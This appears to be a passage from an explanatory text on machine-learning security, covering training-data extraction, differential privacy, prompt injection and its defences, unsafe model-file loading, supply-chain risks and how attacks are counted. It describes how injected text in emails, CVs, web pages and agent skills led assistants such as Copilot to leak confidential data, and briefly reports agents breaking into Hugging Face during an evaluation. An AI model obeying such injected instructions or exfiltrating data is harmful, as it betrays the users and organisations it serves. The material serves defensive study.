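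Text that appears many times in the training data is easier to extract. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to emit over 10,000 distinct passages of memorised training text for $200, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. One of their prompts asked it to repeat a word forever. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four later commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more. The researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded 95.8% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue and yielded 4.0%. The settings differed between models, so the percentages are a poor basis for comparing developers.

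These results are compatible because a famous novel appears across the web in far more quotations and pirated copies than a typical web page does. The privacy concern is a private document that has been widely copied, such as a leaked email thread, and average figures are a poor guide to that risk.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record. A training procedure *M* satisfies it with parameter *ε* if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

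P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

Let *D* contain the record, let *D*′ lack it, and let *S* be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The inequality then limits his true-positive rate to at most exp(*ε*) times his false-positive rate. With *ε* = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, he finds at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of the members. Like the certified radius in randomised smoothing, this bound holds whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power he has.

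The guarantee weakens quickly as *ε* grows. At *ε* = 8, a plausible value in practice, exp(*ε*) is almost 3,000, and the bound allows an attack to identify nearly every member at the same false-positive rate. Actual attacks usually do much worse than the bound allows, but the evidence for that extra protection comes from experiments rather than the proof.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training steps. They compute a separate gradient for each example, shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and add random noise to the sum. Because no example can shift the sum by more than the limit, the noise can hide whether a particular example was used. Limiting the gradients resembles the truncation used against poisoning and has the same drawback with rare examples.

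Google's VaultGemma, from September 2025, shows how much differential privacy reduces a language model's performance. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with *ε* of at most 2, and put its performance roughly level with that of ordinary models from five years earlier. At that *ε*, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate can identify no more than about 0.74% of the training records, each of which is a stretch of 1,024 tokens. (The formal guarantee also allows a tiny extra probability, about one in 10 billion.) If a secret occurs in ten records, the guarantee for the secret as a whole has an *ε* of 20, which is too weak to provide any practical limit. Developers can reduce this problem by deleting duplicates before training, and this may matter more than the noise for text that exists in many slightly different copies.

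Differential privacy does not stop someone from copying a model by distillation. The copier wants what the model has learned from millions of records together, which private training is meant to preserve.

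## Prompt injection and attacks on the software around the model

An attacker who uses prompt injection may never query the model himself. He puts instructions in something the model will read for somebody else, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line to his CV telling the model to approve it. The line could be hidden from the recruiter as white text on a white page, and the model would still read it because it receives the characters and not their colour.

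### Instructions and data in one stream

The recruiter gives a language model an instruction, *p*, and a CV, *d*. The recruiter wants a function of two separate inputs, *f*(*p*, *d*), in which the CV can affect the score but not the task. The model instead computes *f*(*p* ⊕ *d*), where ⊕ joins the two texts end to end. The joined text does not determine where *p* ends, because a longer instruction followed by a shorter CV could produce the same string.

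Developers therefore put markers between the parts, and they can reserve special tokens that outsiders cannot type. These markers show where the boundary is but do not enforce it. The same parameters process the tokens on both sides, so a marker helps only to the extent that training makes the model treat the two sides differently. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, attributes the vulnerability to this lack of isolation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust.

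Whether an instruction in a document is a prompt injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An assistant asked to summarise the document should treat that line as part of the text to summarise, but for an assistant asked to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. A rule based only on the document will get one of these cases wrong.

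### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name and builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query, perhaps so that it returns every customer. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a blank where the name should go. The database works out the query's structure before it receives the name. It then treats whatever the visitor types as a name to search for, even if it is SQL.

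Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so a prompt cannot include a placeholder whose contents the model will treat only as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

The comparison also fails because people ask assistants to read a message and do what it requires, whereas nobody wants a customer's name to decide which query a database runs. Wang, Li and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly leave out tasks that require acting on outside text, which makes defences that ignore such text look more useful than they are.

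David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does. That seems right about the model itself, but the software around it can still enforce a boundary, and the strongest defences against prompt injection rely on that.

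### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions, while in indirect injection he places them in material that the model processes during someone else's session. Some cases fall between the two. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. The prompt arrives as the user's own request, although the user never wrote or saw it. Microsoft counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

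Usage varies for direct attacks. In *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, an article for Microsoft, Ho treats "direct prompt attack" and "jailbreak" as the same thing. Separating them by what goes wrong is more useful. A jailbreak overcomes a refusal that applies to everyone, whereas an injection gets the model to obey the wrong person, and the act itself may be ordinary. Forwarding a contract is normal when an assistant's owner asks for it, so training the model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection when the instruction comes from a stranger's email.

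Injection is harder to distinguish from evasion. Both change the input to a trained model, and the candidate who gets a bad CV approved achieves the same result as a spammer whose message passes a filter. But an evasion attacker searches for an input that the model misjudges at its assigned task, while an injection attacker gives the model a different task, often in plain language and without any search.

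### From an email to a data leak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and documents. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, and disclosed the vulnerability in June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it outside research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

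The EchoLeak attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company, which the employee did not have to open. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the email mentioned a topic employees often ask about, such as rules on leave. When the employee later asked Copilot about that topic, Copilot retrieved the email as relevant and put it in the same context as the employee's confidential information. The model then followed the instructions in the email, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and the request sent the information to the attacker.

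*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three protections that should have stopped it: a classifier for injected prompts, a filter that removed outside links and a policy on which servers the page could contact. The later steps did not depend on an error by the language model. A stricter policy on outgoing requests would have prevented the leak even if the attacker had fully controlled the model.

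Outsiders also cannot tell from the published facts exactly what went wrong inside the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer marking might help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) attributes this and similar leaks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of these cannot leak data in this way, but one that reads its owner's files, processes incoming mail and sends replies has all three by design.

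### Marking and filtering outside text

Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. One probabilistic defence is marking, in which the developer might insert a special character between all the words of an outside document and tell the model never to take instructions from text marked this way. Developers can also train the model on marked data by inserting a stray instruction into the data part of a training example and rewarding only the answer to the original request. This training requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

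A filter works with any model because it cleans the text before the model processes it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters as such a filter. They started with about 19,000 harmless examples, each containing a request and accompanying data, and made three more copies of each with an instruction from elsewhere inserted into the data. They trained the filter to remove the inserted instruction and to leave clean data unchanged. The filter also receives the user's request, because deleting every command would ruin text such as an email containing a to-do list, which the user may have asked about.

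One test of DataFilter used AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office and travel tasks that yields 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The protected model was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The most effective style of attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases without a defence, 30.9% with marking and 0.0% with the filter. Across three benchmarks, the most successful attack on each succeeded despite the filter in an average of 2.2% of cases, and the protected model's usefulness fell by about 1%.

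These are good results against the attacks tested, but an average of 2% is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If each of 100 emails had an independent 2% chance of getting through, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. The DataFilter team left out attacks that use automated search to find effective wording, and they accept that the most sophisticated of these could defeat their filter. Wang, Li and colleagues found that this gap is common. In their review, 14 of the 37 attack papers used automated search, but researchers still evaluated defences mainly on handwritten attacks.

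A filter that examines each document separately may also miss an attack split between documents, because each part might look harmless on its own. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration against the coding agent Devin in which one web page contained half of the malicious plan and a second page contained the rest.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it fewer tools, the functions it calls to send mail or run commands. If the user asks for a summary of today's mail, the software can let the agent read mail but not send it, so an injected instruction to forward a file fails. David C cites a more general rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could.

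CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses one model to turn the user's request into a plan without seeing any outside text, and another to process that text. This provides some of the protection of a parameterised query, because the plan fixes the structure of the task before the untrusted data arrives. The software also checks each use of a tool against a policy.

Chang and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences on all 40 office tasks in one part of AgentDojo, each paired with a randomly chosen attack. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent model that resisted all 40 original attacks without added defences. The researchers then had another model rewrite each attack so that it applied only under a stated condition, stayed on the topic of the user's task and changed what an action contained but not which tools the agent used.

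| Defence | How it works | Successful rewritten attacks, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7 |
| CaMeL | Plans without seeing outside text | 1 |
| PromptArmor | Has a language model find and remove injections | 3 |
| DeBERTa detector | Classifies outside text with a small model | 3 |
| SecAlign-70B | A different model, trained to resist injection | 7 |
| MELON | Compares behaviour with and without the user's task | 8 |

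With so few cases, the difference between seven and eight is not meaningful, and even one against three is weak evidence. The differences in usefulness are much larger. Under attack, the agent completed 36 of the 40 user tasks with PromptArmor, 16 with the small detector and 11 with CaMeL. CaMeL's figure is probably low because many tasks cannot be planned in advance, as the right next step depends on what a document contains. Wang, Li and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this kind, and none combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

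Asking the user to approve each important action avoids some of this loss. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it. Approval is less effective when an attack changes only a detail, such as the account number in a payment request, because a user who expects the request may not check the number.

### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through every step. In a simple version, each piece of text has a trust level *t* (1 for the user's words, 0 for an outsider's) and a secrecy level *s* (1 for confidential material, 0 otherwise). Anything computed from several pieces gets the lowest *t* and the highest *s* among them. The software blocks anything with *t* = 0 and *s* = 1 from being sent to an outside address.

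In EchoLeak, the attacker's email would have *t* = 0 and *s* = 0, and the employee's confidential notes would have *t* = 1 and *s* = 1. An answer based on both would have *t* = 0 and *s* = 1. The employee could still read it, but the software would block the image request without needing a classifier to recognise the email as malicious. Microsoft's FIDES is a system of this general kind for agents.

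The labels spread quickly, however. Once an assistant has read a single outside email, everything it writes afterwards from the same context has *t* = 0, so a strict rule would block many legitimate replies. Labels can also get lost. Chang and colleagues point out that if an injected instruction gets into an agent's long-term memory, the agent may later retrieve it as trusted guidance. Labels also don't prevent an outsider's document from misleading the user. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice for $500, and the invoice contains an instruction to report the total as $50. Showing him a summary with the wrong total breaks no rule, because he asked for a summary of that invoice.

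### Model files that run code

Attackers can also target the software that loads the model. Programmers often save models in pickle, a file format for Python, the usual programming language for machine learning. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to arbitrary functions. Opening a malicious file can therefore run the attacker's code with the user's permissions before the model makes any predictions. The attacker breaks into the user's computer rather than manipulating the model's learned behaviour, but relies on the victim opening the file to use the model.

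One response is to use formats that hold only data. Keras, a library for building neural networks, stores a model's design in JSON, a text format for structured data, and offers a "safe mode" for loading it. Skops, a library for saving simpler models, also uses JSON and requires the user to approve unfamiliar components. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined the code of both libraries in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which allowed a malicious file to run arbitrary code during loading.

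A JSON file can determine which code runs, even though it contains no code itself. For example, an entry might give the next layer's type as "Dense" and its size as 64. The loader looks up "Dense" in the installed software and calls it with the number 64. If the loader accepts any name, an attacker can write a file that names a function that runs system commands and gives the command as the "size". The file's safety therefore depends on how strictly the loader checks names, and all six flaws were in the loading software.

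To see whether a second line of defence would help, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Of the five model-sharing sites they studied, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads.

| Library | Flaw in the loading software | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Accepted functions from outside Keras as layers | Unsafe |
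| Keras | Let a file use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras | Ignored the safe mode setting for an older file format | Unsafe |
| Skops | Left unchecked the field that chose what to access | Safe |
| Skops | Checked a field that the loader then ignored | Safe |
| Skops | Switched to a pickle-based loader without warning | Unsafe |

The two "Safe" labels are the most worrying result. None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so the label meant only that they had found nothing they were built to detect. The scanners also flagged a harmless Keras model because it contained a type of layer that can hold code. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had identified 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but given such false alarms, these issues are not necessarily attacks.

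The maintainers have fixed all six flaws, but the history of the Keras fixes shows why more may follow. After the first report, Keras restricted loading to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The second flaw let attackers use functions within those modules. When Digregorio and colleagues reported the third, Google's security team at first declined to treat it as a vulnerability. The team said safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary and told them that "models are code". The Keras maintainers fixed it anyway. Practitioners the researchers surveyed felt much more comfortable loading a model with safe mode on.

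More restricted file formats reduce the risk. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries, describes a model using a limited set of predefined operations, so a file has far fewer ways to reach other code. However, ONNX does not support every model and is poorly suited to further training. Users can also load only the parameters, which are just numbers, but they then have to get the code for the model's design separately. If that code comes from the same untrusted source, most of the risk remains. Anyone who must open an untrusted model can run it on an isolated machine without passwords or private data, as they would an untrusted program.

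### Packages and third-party models

Even a strict file format gives no protection if an attacker has tampered with the loader. Machine learning projects install dozens of packages from public collections, and installing or importing a package can run its code. An attacker can take over a maintainer's account and publish a malicious update, or publish a package whose name differs by one letter from a popular one. Other software projects face the same attacks, but the computers used for machine learning often hold valuable training data and parameters, and a malicious package can alter either without touching the model file that a scanner inspects.

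Developers can pin each package to a specific version and check its cryptographic hash, as with downloaded training data. This keeps out a malicious new release but also delays security fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras released a fix for the first flaw, people still downloaded versions from 2023 more often than most newer ones. The researchers consider this a hint, though not proof, of slow adoption.

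Model-sharing sites have similar problems with names and origins. PyTorch Hub, for instance, downloads a model's code from a public repository and runs it without a scan or integrity check. File scanners can also miss a backdoor in a model that loads safely, because they look for code that runs on loading and do not test how the model responds to a trigger.

Even a text file can be a dangerous dependency for an agent. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration with a "skill", a set of written instructions that an agent loads when needed. Someone added commands to a legitimate skill about security practices, using characters that the model can read but people cannot see. Because the user had installed the skill deliberately, a defence that restricts only untrusted sources would not have blocked the commands.

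## Attacks recorded in practice and how they are counted

Apart from the Gmail spammers and the alleged distillers, nearly everyone who attacked a model in the preceding sections was a researcher. It is hard to say how often people other than researchers attack models, partly because the available figures measure five different things.

Recorded incidents are the entries in a collection of reported attacks. Access is whether outsiders can reach the data, queries, outputs or parameters that an attack needs. The other three quantities come from survey answers. Experience of attack is whether respondents report having experienced one, estimated risk is how likely they think an attack is on their own system, and concern is how relevant they rate an attack that the survey describes. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, with separate questions on all three.

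Imagine an insurer whose model approves small car repair claims from photographs. The head of data science answers the survey.

| Quantity | Question | Answer for this insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Does any database list an attack on it? | No |
| Access | Can outsiders send photographs and see the decisions? | Yes, any customer can |
| Experience of attack | Has she met an attack? | Yes, a customer edited a photograph last spring |
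| Estimated risk | How likely is an attack in the next 12 months? | About 5%, because software now checks for edits |
| Concern | How relevant is evasion? | Very relevant, because one garage with a working trick could file hundreds of claims |

The databases have no entry because the insurer told nobody. Her last two answers can be consistent, because people judging an attack's relevance also consider how much it would cost. Low concern is just as ambiguous, since respondents whose models no outsider can reach have good reason not to worry. It therefore helps to ask about access directly, as *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) did with 271 practitioners.

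Estimates of risk can also differ greatly from the number of recorded attacks. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Keyword searches are a crude test because journalists rarely use either term, but so few results would be surprising if the prediction had been close to correct.

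### What attackers do to commercial systems

Four of the six researchers behind that search worked for technology or security companies, and their paper includes three case studies from industry. One describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam, which look in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity such as posting too fast, and forbidden content. Evasion research usually targets a classifier like those in the content layer. As with Gmail, a spammer has to get past every layer, and when Facebook blocks him he typically can't tell which layer caught him. The check for automation also stops the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks need.

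For the second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues searched for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On some pages they had left out the name or the logo. These tricks are decades old and need no gradients, though the researchers accept that only the attackers know for certain how they made the pages.

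The analysts saw only pages that confused the detector. Gradient attacks often leave a model confident in its wrong answer, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits. If a phisher had used one to make the detector confidently accept a page as harmless, the analysts would never have seen that page. The case study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common among such pages, but weaker evidence that phishers don't use sophisticated ones.

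The remaining case study is a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each still looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. These counts, which researchers often use to measure the effort behind an attack, seem to be a poor guide to how much work each team did. The team with 320 queries, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, made its final submission on the last of the 42 days, while the person who came third, working alone, had finished by day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated them and spent little effort of its own.

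Apruzzese and colleagues reasonably draw a lesson from the contest about human time and expertise. It gives weaker support to the view that skilled attackers have no use for academic methods. The winners had planned to copy the detectors by querying them, but gave up when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred queries. A criminal who wasn't competing to make the fewest queries might have kept to the plan.

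The paper compares these cases with the 88 studies from leading security conferences mentioned earlier. Of those studies, 89% considered only deep learning, 27% never mentioned economics, and only 20% ran experiments on real machine learning systems. About 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have an obvious reason to evade a detector.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) states that attackers overwhelmingly choose simple means, namely phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers, over attacks optimised against a model. It cites the Apruzzese paper and a 2024 incident study for this, so it restates the older evidence and adds no new confirmation.

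One reply is that attackers prefer cheap attacks only while they work. Suppose that blurring a logo costs a phisher $1 per page and gets half the pages past the detector, so each success costs $2. A page optimised to evade the detector costs $9 and gets through 90% of the time, or $10 per success, so the phisher will use blurring. If the company then trains its detector on blurred logos and only 5% get through, each success by blurring costs $20, and the phisher will do better with optimised pages. On this view, sophisticated attacks are rare because simpler ones cost less per success against present defences, and their rarity is very weak evidence that a model would withstand one.

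Konstantin Berlin of Sophos thinks the engineering costs criminals more than the optimisation. He asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already get past detection. His position is hard to fault for this year's budget, but it depends on the more common attacks continuing to succeed and the engineering remaining expensive. Someone who builds a good tool can sell it to others, who each pay only a fraction of what it cost to build.

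### What the incident collections contain

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), the study that Pustozerova and colleagues cite, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and arrived at 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because somebody had not followed ordinary good practice in security or privacy. The study suggests that access control may give some protection against direct attacks on a model, but it found little research on what good practice would be for such attacks. It also reports that published accounts leave out crucial facts about the company and the application, which makes the attackers' motives hard to study.

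Other collections are much larger. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine of them, using figures that a later version of the paper dates to June 2025. The smallest had 31 entries and the largest over 4,500, mostly because their compilers defined an entry differently. The table adds newer figures where they exist.

| Collection | What an entry describes | Entries |
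|---|---|---|
| AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | An incident or hazard involving AI, mostly from the media | over 4,500 (June 2025) |
| huntr | A security flaw that a registered user submitted | over 1,500 (June 2025) |
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near miss involving AI, with or without an attacker | over 1,200 (2025) |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack on an AI system, or a realistic exercise | 57 (May 2026) |
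| Grosse and colleagues | An AI security incident | 32 (2024) |

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 279 additions to the AI Incident Database since the start of 2025. The database can include cases where a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user or a fraudster uses a deepfake. Bieringer and colleagues found that six of the nine collections include crimes committed with AI as well as attacks on it. Quoting the total as the number of attacks on machine learning systems therefore overstates that number many times over.

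ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies of their use. According to *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the case studies come from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. MITRE applies a stricter rule to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The ATT&CK *Contribute* page rules out laboratory demonstrations, and also red-team exercises unless real adversaries have used the same behaviour.

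Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each ATLAS technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. The labels apply to techniques, not case studies, so readers still have to check each case study to count how many had a hostile attacker.

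ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025 and 57 by the following May, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders. This 73% rise came from more people looking for cases and publishing them faster, so it does not measure growth in attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies helped to produce more than 20 new case studies, and that MITRE moved to monthly releases.

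### Four hard cases

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with the public in 2016. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. CyberDefenders lists this as data poisoning, which seems right because the users deliberately changed what the system had learned. The coordination makes it an attack. If thousands of people had been rude to Tay independently, without meaning to change it, the model might have ended up much the same, and the episode would have been a design failure. The number of attacks recorded also depends heavily on the unit of counting, since this one incident contained a great many hostile messages.

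A demonstration by researchers is harder to classify. In 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a copy, found inputs that the copy misjudged, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have denied. ATLAS includes this case, which was a complete extraction and evasion attack on a working system. It would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition, which requires harm. CyberDefenders describes the ATLAS case studies as "real attacks on real systems", but that description fits this case only if a company's test of its own defences counts as a real attack. It seems better to treat such exercises as evidence that an attack works and to exclude them from any figure for how often attacks happen.

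Suppose a hospital leaves the training data for a diagnostic model in an online folder without a password, and a stranger downloads it. Several of these databases could include the case, because it harms patients and the data belonged to a machine learning project. But the failure was in ordinary access control, and nobody attacked the model. The case should therefore be included in a count of all security losses around AI, but not in one meant to show whether anyone uses membership inference.

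In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Although the victim was a machine learning company, the agents used conventional hacking methods, so the case belongs with intrusions rather than attacks on machine learning systems.

### Attacks missing from the record

Before an attack can be counted, someone has to notice it, disclose it and record it in a database. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks in a year, system owners notice 20% of them and disclose 10% of those, and the editors of a database find half of the disclosures. The database then has 10 entries. If better monitoring doubles the share that owners notice, the database will have 20 entries, even though the number of attacks is the same.

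Owners probably notice only a small share of backdoors and of membership inference attacks, which can consist of ordinary queries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that existing incident-handling procedures largely don't cover model tampering, model theft or adversarial inputs, and that there is no clear way to detect these attacks or trace who was responsible. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

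Owners who do notice an attack have reasons not to report it. Bieringer and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to verify or reproduce an attack without the model or its data, which companies want to keep secret. In ordinary software, researchers can often share just the faulty part of a program. Only one of the nine collections used anonymous reports. Since 2024, MITRE has run a scheme through which anyone can submit an incident, but it passes the anonymised data to a group of trusted contributors. This may persuade more companies to report attacks, but those attacks can stay out of the public record.

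The law does not yet fill the gap. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents from August 2026, but amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Bieringer and colleagues also observe that the duty to report depends on the harm an incident causes, not on how it came about. For example, a rival who extracts a company's model might cause no harm that the Act covers.

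### Entries that inflate the record

Duplicates are the simplest source of overcounting. The AI Incident Database had over 1,600 reports in August 2022, while *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents from it for the period to the end of 2024. The older number is larger because it counts reports, and several reports can cover the same incident. The study then removed duplicates and kept only incidents linked to 47 AI vendors, which left 320. Even the database's editors find the boundaries of an incident hard to define. Its *Related Work* page lists a paper by some of them on incidents with unclear dates, multiple events and uncertain reports.

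Labels introduce further errors. MIT's *Incident view*, a tool for exploring the same database, can filter for incidents that involve malicious actors, but a language model assigned the labels from the submitted reports. If the model wrongly labels 2% of 1,000 accidents as malicious, it adds 20 false attacks, which is a lot when the true number may be a few dozen.

Surveys can uncover attacks that were never published and so appear in no database, but respondents decide what to call an attack. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* asked people whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and then asked them to describe the most severe one. The descriptions help researchers set aside ordinary failures, which readers can't do if a survey reports only the share who answered yes. The result also depends on who answers, because a company that has just dealt with a breach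 may be keener to take part than one that has never thought about such attacks.

Security companies also publish counts, and they profit when customers are worried. Adversa AI advertises a report with lessons from 16 real-world cases and states that prompt-based exploits make up 35.3% of all documented AI incidents. No whole number of cases out of 16 gives 35.3%, so the percentage must come from some other set of incidents. Even if the figure is correct, a share of documented incidents does not measure a company's chance of being attacked. Estimating that would require knowing how many similar systems were in use and how many of them had been targeted.

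## How many deployed systems give attackers the access they need

Nobody has a complete list of the machine learning systems in use, but researchers can ask the people who build them what outsiders can access. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners in 2023. Attackers need some form of access, so the share of systems that provide it is a rough upper limit on the share they could attack.

### Recruitment and questions

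The researchers recruited unpaid participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023, first among personal contacts and then through Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups for machine learning practitioners. They accepted anyone currently working with AI, except people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 70 answered only some of the questions. About half (51.7%) worked on models already in production. Most of the others were still building models or evaluating uses for them, so some systems in the results were not yet deployed.

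The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions: 13 about respondents and their employers, 23 about their AI work and 7 about security. Anyone with several projects had to pick one, "for example your favorite". Respondents were asked whether the training data, the parameters, the test data (the researchers' term for inputs at deployment) and the outputs were "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". Two more questions covered how many outputs a third party could see and how many it could request.

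Grosse and colleagues then listed what each attack requires and counted the respondents whose answers met those conditions.

| What outsiders could reach | Attack this allows | Share of the 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Black-box evasion, extraction, membership inference | 32.8% |
| Nothing | None directly | 25.1% |
| Training data | Poisoning | 6.6% |
| Training data and inputs | Backdoor | 4.7% |
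| Parameters and inputs | White-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Inputs, without the parameters | Black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Inputs and outputs | Model extraction | 35.3% |
| Inputs and outputs | Membership inference | 37.3% |

The last two rows differ although both attacks need the same access, apparently because the researchers excluded models whose parameters were already open, since nobody needs to extract those. Missing answers also make the percentages look low. Only 203 people answered all the access questions behind the first two rows, but the paper divides by 271. Among those 203, 44% opened only inputs and outputs, and about a third opened nothing.

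"Nothing" may also include systems that attackers can reach. The published results separate only open from closed, so answers of "under access control" seem to count as closed. An insurer whose customers log in before uploading photographs might therefore count as closed, although any customer could attack its system. The accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation also had logins. The true shares of systems accessible to attackers willing to become customers are probably higher than the published figures.

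### Public data and borrowed models

Most respondents (71.6%) kept their training data closed, but many of them had drawn some of it from public sources. Of these respondents, 47.1% used no public data, while at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources, including 17% who took over half. An attacker who can't reach the company's copy may be able to alter the data before the company collects it. If attackers could tamper with every public source, the share of respondents exposed to poisoning would rise from 6.6% to over a third. That is an upper limit because outsiders can't edit every public source. They can change a Wikipedia article, for example, but not a weather service's archive.

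Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained. Such a model might already contain a backdoor. The 4.7% in the table does not include this risk, because it covers only attacks made through the company's own data.

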